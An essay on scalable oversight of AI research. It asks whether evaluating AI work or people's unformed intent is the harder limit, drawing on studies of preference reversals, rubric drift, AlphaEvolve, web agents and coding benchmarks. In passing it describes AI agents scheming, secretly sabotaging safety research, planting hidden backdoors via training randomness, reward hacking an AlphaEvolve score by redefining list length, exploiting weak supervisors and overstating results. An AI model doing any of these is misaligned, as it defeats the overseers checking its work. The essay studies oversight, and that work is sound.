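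This is why correlation and volume are among the five reasons. Agents that share weights, training and data are likely to share mistakes, and they can write papers faster than anyone can trace how the papers are connected. Papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that relied on agents being unable to do so would fail at once. An assessor could rely on a few key papers instead, but if an agent chose them, she would be trusting its judgement about which papers matter.

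### Is evaluation easier than generation?

The everyday observation that checking work is usually easier than doing it counts against this case. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave this as one of his main reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If it holds for alignment research, people can let AI systems do the research and spend their own time checking it.

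Leike finds many cases where judging something is easier than doing or making it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones that they could never build. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are quick to check but apparently slow to find. The same seems true even of academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours reading it, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

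Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The computer science example concerns NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing a solution. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but there is no general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will. In the conference example, NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its papers, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy here, because committees that share a bias will agree about the papers it leads them to misjudge.

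Leike gives counterexamples of his own. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognising one in the encrypted data is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test them without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market. Two other examples concern AI more directly. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer unaware of the trick would miss it. If code may be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it.

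How hard evaluation is depends largely on which property people want to check. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking that it works properly is quick. The secretary could check that her recipe site worked on the afternoon it arrived, but she would learn nothing about the passwords by doing so.

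Even when evaluation is easier than generation, it can cost too much to evaluate everything an AI does. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the limit is then the budget for each judgement. That is more hopeful than an inability to understand the work, because a company can spend more or find cheaper ways to check. If larger models learn from fewer examples, a company could also buy a few careful judgements instead of many hasty ones.

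### Critique, debate and decomposition

AI might help people check work that is too hard for them to check alone. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes one language model that writes a large program and another that looks for bugs in it. A person who would never have found a bug can often confirm it when shown the input that triggers it and the faulty line of code. This method, called *critique*, helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries in an early trial. A critic that reports nothing is less informative, because the code may be sound or the critic may have missed something.

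Recursive reward modelling repeats this step. It starts with tasks that people can judge unaided, then uses each assistant to help train the next on harder ones. Leike points out that people soon depend on assistants whose work they cannot judge directly, and that it is hard to know which tasks an assistant can be trusted with. An assistant might recognise when its supervisors cannot judge its work and exploit this.

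In debate, the opponent can direct the judge to the weakest step of an argument, which may be much easier to judge than the whole. But sometimes a claim is false and the opponent cannot show why. Suppose one side claims that a huge number is prime. The opponent can run a statistical test which shows that the number has divisors without revealing any of them, but if the judge insists on seeing a divisor, the opponent cannot refute the claim. Leike replies that the opponent could explain the test, and the judge could accept it as evidence. He finds it harder to deal with a model that has a reliable hunch it cannot justify. In that case he would discard the model's work, even though some of it would be good.

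Reviewers who recognize when they can't check something can protect themselves by discarding it. This doesn't help the reviewers in Premise 2, who are wrong without knowing it.

Decomposition breaks a judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, then combines the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the pieces will still need difficult judgement. In a safety assessment, for example, one piece might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the agent the company wants to release. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

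Their other, more serious doubt is about putting the answers back together. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which valid steps from true premises guarantee the conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities. In the example of the ten papers, every piece was right but the total was wrong by a factor of forty, so a judge who checked each paper in turn would have found nothing to correct. Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that this is impossible to fix, and they propose developing protocols that account for the correlations.

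Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues had made little progress on judgements of this kind, despite spending much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers did not benefit from reasoning, so their methods helped little. He remains optimistic, partly because he thinks people only need to build an AI researcher as good as themselves, whose work they could still read and understand.

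### Judging the work or its source

People who cannot judge a piece of work often judge its source instead. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can check the equations or look up who wrote it, and most people would do some of each.

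People's success at judging each other's research does not automatically carry over to research by AIs. In an argument about human research, Leike says that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. But people who assess a colleague's work usually have good reason to think she was trying to get it right. Carlsmith observes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so its work has to withstand closer scrutiny.

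Judging the process behind AI research means predicting how a system that does well on work people can check will behave on work they cannot. Researchers can look for evidence in behavioural experiments and in the model's internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues discuss relying on the same kind of generalisation to train models. For example, a company might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also becomes good at designing new tests that reveal dishonesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill has carried over, someone also has to evaluate the new designs, so the training does not remove the original difficulty of evaluation.

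Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Judging research is easier still when there is a number to improve. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI systems acting as researchers had outperformed 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each, at reducing ten well-characterised alignment failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the AI systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as setting an overall strategy, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He expects large amounts of automated experimental work would help to check it.

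Yet he also accepts that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry about that step.

### Does the central example show unformed intent?

Someone who thinks unformed intent is the limit could take "measuring what you care about" as evidence for her own view, because a researcher who cannot say which measurements matter may not have settled what she cares about. From outside, a fuzzy task on which experts disagree looks much like a case of unformed intent. Stating the goal in one sentence doesn't show that the intent is formed, since a client can say "build us a good website" without having decided what she wants.

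The fuzziness also seems to undermine premise 2. Human judgement can be systematically wrong only if there is a right answer, and without a settled criterion there may not be one. If an agent mentions a serious flaw in its work only on page forty of its report, researchers might not form a view on whether that is dishonest until they have read hundreds of such reports, and they might change it as they read. Even "scheming" is defined in different ways. Some definitions cover only agents that behave well in training in order to gain power later, while the one Bowkis and colleagues use also covers other agents. Two laboratories could agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it was scheming, and no experiment can determine how much risk either should accept.

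Those who think evaluation is the limit should concede part of this argument, because borderline cases and acceptable levels of risk are questions about what people want. Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing is partly a question about what people want too, and Bowkis and colleagues also count it as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

Even if the laboratory adopts one definition of scheming, rules on page forty, and accepts a risk of one in a thousand, it still does not know what this agent will do after release. In the example of the ten papers, everyone could have agreed on these points beforehand, and the assessor would still have approved an agent whose real risk was about 25 times the limit.

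One way to separate the two problems is to imagine an oracle that truthfully reports what the agent would do in any situation. Disagreements that its reports would settle are about evaluation, and the rest are about intent. The oracle could report whether the agent would secretly sabotage the next round of safety research, which nobody in the dispute wants under any definition. Such failures are the main danger in the scenario that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so their example belongs mostly to the evaluation side. "Fuzzy" here means that an answer exists but people have no reliable rule for getting to it from the evidence. The oracle could not help with page forty until the researchers had decided what they meant by honesty.

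## Do people have an intent before they see results?

A complete and accurate prediction of what an agent will do would be little help to someone who has not yet decided what she wants from the agent. The first disagreement between the two views is about how often people are in that position.

One way to test this is to check whether people reach the same standard regardless of which drafts they see first or how the question is asked. Psychologists ran such tests long before there were AI agents to supervise.

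### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of bets, and later to bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair gave a better chance of winning, and the other offered a bigger prize. In one pair, described by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet gave a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the riskier one gave a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average, the two bets were worth nearly the same, about $3.85 and $3.93. Students who chose the safer bet often still bid more for the riskier one.

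Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed one student about two bets of this kind, played for points. The safer bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance in 36 of losing 100. The riskier bet gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150. He chose the safer bet all three times, but Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded bids of 400 points for it each time, and of 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

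His choices were consistent with each other, and so was the order of his bids, so carelessness doesn't explain the reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people bid by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the bet's other features. Choosing has no such starting point, so the prize matters more in a bid than in a choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

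In a 1995 paper on "the construction of preference", Paul Slovic concluded more broadly that people build a preference when someone asks for one, out of whatever considerations seem relevant at the time (summarised in *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In his view, they have no complete ranking of options beforehand for a question to reveal. On this account, the student had no preference between the two bets until Lichtenstein asked, and her two ways of asking produced two different preferences.

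A sceptic could reasonably reply that the student may have preferred the safer bet all along, and that seeing "1,600" distorted his bids. A reversal shows that at least one way of asking distorts a preference or creates it, but it doesn't show which way of asking is responsible or whether the preference existed beforehand.

The student also had an aim, winning points, and nothing suggests that it changed. But the bets were worth about 385 and 386 points on average, so he could not choose between them on that basis alone. He had to decide how much risk to accept for a bigger prize, and he decided differently when he bid and when he chose. Of Fourati and colleagues' three kinds of change (revealed, refined and constituted), this looks most like refinement, since a broad aim became more specific. Similarly, the secretary of the recipe club might choose the plainer of two layouts when she sees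 them side by side, but give the one with large photographs a higher mark out of ten. The experiments don't show how often a project that someone cares about depends on such close choices.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. People compare or rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. This method assumes that the raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often do not, and sort ratings into four classes. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to say something. A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot and that might differ on another day. A *measurement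 artifact* comes from the procedure, for example when a rater misreads the task. The fourth class, *genuine preference*, is the only one that fits the method's assumption.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public set of ratings, for raters who had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not fully settled. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

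The 44 cases are weak evidence of how common unformed preferences are, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. In about four-fifths of the 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by less than 15 points. The researchers also classified the cases by their content, without asking the raters what they had been thinking. The person who rated the greeting may not have cared how a chatbot says hello, and that kind of indifference is not an obstacle to oversight.

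In PluriHarms, a second set of ratings, raters scored how harmful various requests to an AI were. Two of the requests asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to the request that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that described the same thing in more technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. But the rater may have objected to reactor sabotage all along and failed to recognise it in the technical wording. In that case, the rater already had a standard but evaluated the technical request incorrectly.

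This could also explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Someone who recognises a danger however it is phrased will be both stricter and more consistent than someone who recognises it only in plain words. Ghafouri and colleagues do not test this explanation. They do show that the inconsistency affects the results, since leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

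The raters were judging requests and answers unrelated to their own plans. A mathematician who spends weeks on a problem she chose has more reason than they did to know what she wants.

### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by writing programs. The user describes a problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluation function that scores each new program. Language models then rewrite the programs repeatedly, building on the versions that score well. A run can last days and produce tens of thousands of programs, so the user relies on the evaluation function to score nearly all of them.

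For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave an AI system to 11 senior mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and published several papers on their findings. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the development team and logged their experiments. The researchers observed *intentmaking*, which they define as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. It alternates with *sensemaking*, in which the user works out what the results mean.

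For example, in one exchange of messages, a participant wanted to use as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a space of many dimensions) as possible to cut every edge in a geometric problem. AlphaEvolve was making little progress because the score counted only complete solutions, so it didn't show when a failed attempt was close. The participant asked about partial scores, where 5.1 would mean that a solution used six hyperplanes but came close to needing only five. A member of the team suggested rewarding five hyperplanes that cover almost everything. The participant replied that counting the edges cut would be natural, but that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They settled on a high penalty for missed edges, which let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

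The participant's goal stayed the same throughout this conversation, although the score changed a good deal. They wanted every edge cut, both at the start of the conversation and at the end, and rejected a simple measure of progress because it would have made that requirement less clear. At most, the exchange revealed part of a standard that was missing from the first score.

Reward hacking revealed more requirements that users already had but had not stated. The system could not alter the evaluation function, but in one case it created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. No mathematician would have written down beforehand that lists must keep their ordinary length, but anyone asked whether redefining length was an acceptable way to win would have said no at once. One participant described the work as closing loopholes until the system searched for "the thing that you're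 actually looking for", which is how people talk about something they already want.

The paper contains more direct evidence that intent came first. It reports that users often knew what answer they were looking for, and quotes one who was waiting for a score to reach "the interesting region" around −0.5. Earlier users inside the company also typically started with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting as many equal spheres as possible around another one, but they lacked a way to pose the problem that suited AlphaEvolve. For the sphere problem, asking for a program that searches for a good arrangement within a time limit worked better than asking for the arrangement itself.

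Some participants seem to have begun without a full intent. One deliberately spent little time thinking about what the system should do, because they expected it to be easier to see what it guessed and correct it. Another let a run continue in case simpler solutions turned up. The second participant may have refined their goal along the way from "find a better construction" to "find one I can understand", but mathematicians tend to value simplicity anyway, so they may have had this preference from the start.

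The number of experiments also doesn't show whether participants had an intent before they saw results. Each participant ran more than 200 on average, but that count doesn't distinguish reruns that closed a loophole from reruns that pursued a new goal. Nobody recorded the participants' standards before they started, so we can't compare them with their later ones. In the study's clearest cases, participants revealed an intent they already had. These cases suggest that even people who know what they want, and would recognize a cheat, can have great trouble writing down their standard for a machine that judges on their behalf. The difficulty may be greater outside mathematics, where results are usually harder to check by program.

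### How criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues also studied people writing down a standard for a machine. They gave nine industry practitioners, all of whom had built products with language models, up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen. In the task the researchers supplied, a language model read 100 tweets, extracted up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, and wrote a sentence about each one. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad and wrote criteria, which EvalGen turned into automatic tests.

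Shankar and colleagues saw two types of drift, each in five of the nine participants. People added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants started with the rule that everything extracted must be a proper noun, and marked outputs bad if they contained even one exception. After seeing more outputs, both wanted the rule to require only that most items be proper nouns.

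The instructions told the model not to extract hashtags, but some outputs dropped the symbol and kept the name, so that "#Nike" became "Nike". One practitioner thought "Nike" should not appear at all, another wanted the name without the symbol, and a third was unsure, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

These changes differ in kind. A person who adds a criterion after seeing a new mistake would probably have objected to that mistake if asked earlier, so the criterion was only unstated. The hashtag case looks like refinement, since the rule allowed two readings and the third practitioner hadn't yet settled on either. The change from "all" to "most" comes closest to a constituted standard, because outputs that used to fail now pass. But the practitioners may only have lowered their demands to what the model could do, while still wanting what they first asked for.

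One practitioner twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. So even the grades did not always reflect what people wanted at the time.

It is unclear whether the criteria would settle with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed to fit the outputs and new outputs keep coming. They compare the practitioners to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more of the students' work, and to the US Supreme Court justice who in 1964 relied on recognising obscene material when he saw it. The second comparison could support either side, because people can often recognise something by a standard they have had for years but never put into words. The sessions were also too short to show how drift ends, and only three of the nine practitioners went back to revise their criteria in a second round. The researchers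 also chose the tweets, and it is not very surprising if people have no settled view about hashtags in a task they have just been given.

### Drift or overfitting

A statistical model *overfits* when it picks up accidents of the examples it learned from. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that people may do the same with criteria. Its study is useful because, unlike in Shankar's, everyone had to write criteria before seeing any output. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such experts' services. Each participant read a request to an AI, such as one for advice about breakfast cereals, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to the criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

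The experts knew a lot about what they wanted before they read any answers. One dietitian specified that cereals should have less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar, and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. After reading the answers, the experts focused more on presentation. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but then wrote an average of 4.2 each. They explain food to patients for a living, so they had probably taken clarity for granted.

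The experts also reacted to mistakes. When an answer about losing weight recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. She already had a rule against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the new rule mostly extended her list of diets to exclude.

Other additions followed the answers more closely. One answer began by saying whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then required every answer to say so right away. She may have discovered something she wanted, or she may have copied a feature of one answer she liked. The criteria of experts, ordinary users and language models grew more alike at this stage, as all three wrote criteria around features that the answers happened to have. Since the language models did this too, a shift towards the examples is not enough to show that people discovered what they wanted.

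Szymanski and colleagues could not tell whether participants had discovered a settled preference or overfitted to the answers they read, because everyone saw the same three answers to a given request. If half of them had read answers that put the verdict last, a settled preference for hearing it first should have appeared in both groups, while overfitting would have made the groups' preferences differ. Asking the dietitian again after she had read twenty more answers would also help.

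### Finding criteria without a person

If a language model could find the missing criteria by looking at examples, people might not need to look at the examples themselves. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) tried this with spreadsheets. Its system compares AI attempts at the same task and looks for differences that no existing criterion covers. For example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt enters formulas, and another enters the correct totals as fixed values. Both pass a checklist that covers only whether the totals are correct, but the fixed values won't update if someone changes the numbers being added. The system finds this difference by comparing the attempts, then adds a criterion to cover it.

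The finished checklists did better than those the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook. They passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for the model's other checklists, and failed none of the 190 that the benchmark's own checker accepted. Comparing attempts explains little of this improvement, because the main version used one attempt per task and its first drafts did about as well as its revised checklists. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to how the system writes its first draft, which includes using the differences between a reference solution and the original file.

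Comparison helped more when the attempts came from three different families of models. AI agents audited 19 checklists that the system had revised only in this version. They judged that 11 revisions improved the checklist and four made it worse, including one that accepted a mistake all three models had made. The reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

These results favour the view that much of what looks like criteria drift is unstated intent. Nobody had to ask the spreadsheet's owner whether she wanted her totals to update, because nearly everyone does. But comparing attempts only shows that a choice exists. If two drafts of the recipe site differed in whether strangers could read the recipes, a system could point out the difference without knowing which draft the club should want. *RubricCraft* used reference spreadsheets to determine which side was right. It had no human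 judges, so it could not test whether people change their minds after seeing results.

### Changing the order after seeing the menu

People who give everyday tasks to an agent also adjust their requests along the way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company, who supervised or checked a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetizers, work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and do a task of their own.

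Several participants changed their goals after seeing results. Five added things to an order after seeing the options, three changed the format they had asked for, and one asked for a comparison of several sellers when a restaurant's website stopped working. This is the best evidence so far that seeing results changes what people ask for, because it happened in ordinary use and nobody prompted the participants to reflect. It is weaker evidence that their wants were unformed. The participant who added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order may well have liked fries for years, and being asked about sides might have had the same effect as seeing the menu.

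The aquarium task shows the difference between the two kinds of intent more clearly. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed. People already know where they live, so a single question would have prevented the problem. Likewise, one participant who wanted restaurant recommendations wished the agent had asked about budget and whether the diners were vegan.

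Ticket prices also varied from day to day, so "how much will I save?" had no single answer. Three people noticed, and each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Someone who hadn't seen the price list would probably not have had a view on this. Their broad aim of comparing costs became more specific once they saw the prices, so this is a fairly convincing case of refinement. However, a family that only goes out at weekends might have said so beforehand if the agent had known to ask.

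The agent's errors also caused problems in the aquarium task. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave an incorrect answer, even after Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted the standard for any changes the participants had made. Most often, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

In the two later studies, the researchers asked people to check the agent's findings on questions with a definite answer. The last study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them, so the list did draw out unstated intent. But people judged 77% of the answers correctly with the display and 73% without it, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. People who accepted a wrong answer were also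 more confident with the display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it.

None of this shows how much a goal can change during a larger project. People ordering pizza for an evening have little to discover about what they want, and the researchers did not record how firmly anyone held the original goal.

### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied longer projects in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*. They asked 16 designers, researchers and software engineers to think of a project that would take a new member of their team a few months. Each participant then had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI system. The order varied across participants. The projects included a musical instrument that responds to gestures, a tool for writing scripts and a major home renovation.

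The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for a colleague averaged 175. Petridis and colleagues compare the brief for a colleague to a compass, because it gives a direction and leaves the route open, and the brief for the AI to railway tracks, because it lists what to produce, which sources to use and when to stop and report back. The person planning the renovation named the building department, the planning department and other sources for the AI to consult. He would have left these out for a human expert, because an expert who didn't know where to look would not deserve the job.

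The same person wrote both briefs for the same project within an hour, so comparing them helps to separate unstated intent from unformed intent. If the writer had not decided something, she had nothing to add about it for the AI. Most of the extra words must be things she already knew or wanted and trusted a colleague to understand without being told, along with rules to keep the AI from acting hastily. One engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, where a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. He already had that requirement, and a more perceptive AI would not need to be told. The argument is not conclusive, because writing detailed instructions can force a person to decide what she wants.

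In their briefs, participants listed questions they had not answered, such as whether a note-taking tool should be a mobile app. One said people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start. The engineer with the database said a good colleague works out requirements that are "unspoken and probably unexplored", which includes both unstated and unformed intent. Yet participants also said their briefs felt complete and captured the scope they had intended.

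A brief can feel complete to its writer because she has settled everything that matters, or because she has not yet seen anything that would make her doubt it. Petridis and colleagues propose that an AI should produce rough drafts and small trial runs before starting months of work, so that people can discover what they want while it is still easy to change course. Their study could not measure how much people would discover this way, because no AI carried out any of the briefs.

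## Is evaluation still hard when the intent is fixed?

Someone who has specified exactly what they want from an AI still has to check the finished work. The difficulty of checking varies greatly, though those who think evaluation is the limit expect it to be the hard part. A computer can check some work without human judgement. In other cases, people who know exactly what they are looking for do no better than if they had believed whatever the AI told them.

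### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can check every step against fixed rules. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it seems, so nobody has to understand the argument or trust its author.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, so a surprised reader doesn't have to search a long argument for a mistake.

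She does have to check that the formal theorem means what she thinks it means. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, never run out. If n and p are whole numbers from 0 upwards, it reads:

For every n there is a p such that **p > n and** p and p + 2 are both prime.

Now suppose the author makes a small slip and writes:

For every n there is a p such that **if p > n, then** p and p + 2 are both prime.

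The second statement is trivially true, because we can choose p = 0 for every n. Zero is never greater than n, so the condition never applies and the statement holds by default. Lean would rightly accept this proof, since the theorem as written is true, but the theorem establishes nothing about primes.

A mistake in a definition can also be easy to miss. The result on matrix multiplication depends on what counts as an operation. Suppose the definition let a program round numbers down in one step and work with numbers of any length. The program could then pack each matrix of whole numbers into one huge number, multiply the two numbers, and read the answer off the digits, all in about n² steps. The lower bound would then be false, so a reader has to check that the formal definition is the one mathematicians normally use.

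The remaining check is whether the formal statement and its definitions match what the mathematician already intends. The AlphaEvolve users whose scores left a loophole had a similar problem. This check is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and definitions tend to be far shorter than the argument. Formal proof therefore removes nearly all the difficulty of evaluation where people can use it. The bank that wants secure login code could ask for a proof that the code meets a specification, but the specification would have to state what attackers can do, and attackers may do something it leaves out.

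A measurable goal can make checking easy even without a proof. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", but such a claim does little harm when anyone can compare two numbers, so the hard part of this task was inventing a technique rather than evaluating it.

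### Code that a maintainer would merge

Passing the tests is only part of what people want from a change to a large program, because its maintainers will have to read and extend the code for years. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a proposed change.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote two kinds of criteria. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, while the other criteria only raise or lower its score. Ordinary tests check what the code does. The graders check an agent's own tests by running them on the old, broken code, where they should fail. A language model grades qualities such as readability.

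One task asked for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that would print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the same place. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The code therefore violated one of the blocking criteria, and no test of the program's current output could have revealed the violation.

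The maintainers already cared about this kind of thing, so their intent was formed, but expressing it in a way that others could apply took a great deal of work. Lu and colleagues call the design of the criteria "inherently subjective", since a maintainer has to decide which faults should block a merge and how much weight to give the rest. After writing the criteria, the maintainer tries to pass them with a deliberately wrong solution. She then writes a correct solution unlike her first one, to see whether the criteria unfairly fail it. The 40 hours included both stating the intent and checking that the criteria worked.

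Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. The best model in the launch results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. The user didn't ask for the second fix, but the agent can infer that she wants it without asking her.

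These scores show that models often fall short of what maintainers want, but not that maintainers would be unable to tell. If anything, the benchmark is evidence that experts can judge such work well when they have enough time, though a company that merges thousands of changes can't spend 40 hours on each. The benchmark's tasks are private, however, and Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, lists *FrontierCode 1.1* under "Not enough info".

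There is also some evidence that experts miss errors when they work at their normal pace. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle cases that the merged code handled wrongly. In one project, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and people at Cognition confirmed it and told the maintainers. The maintainers already knew that they did not want vulnerabilities, but they overlooked this one.

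### Why few reverts can mean little

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. If reviewers were missing many more flaws because of AI, one might expect teams to revert more of the changes they had merged.

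This is reassuring about faults that break something immediately, but it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody notices. A fault leads to a revert only if someone spots it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of fixing the fault with a later one.

A steady revert rate could hide a problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious flaw, and the team notices 40% of those flaws during the study and reverts half of the changes in which it notices one. The team then reverts 1% of all changes. Now suppose the share with a serious flaw doubles to 10%, while reviewers have less time for each change and notice only 20% of the flaws. The team still reverts 1% of all changes, but the share with an unnoticed flaw has risen from 3% to 8%. Since each developer now makes twice as many changes, the number of unnoticed flaws has risen more than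 fivefold.

Nothing in He and colleagues' figures suggests that this happened. The revert rate would be the same if the AI's code were as good as the developers' own, so counting reverts can't distinguish the two cases. A better test would be to have security engineers spend days examining each change in a random sample of merged changes, or to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers catch.

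### Epoch tries to automate itself

There are fewer tests for research and design work. Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire, and got one attempt with no human help.

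*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models still did not meet the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% when graded by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so people who read the work saw a large difference that automatic scoring had missed.

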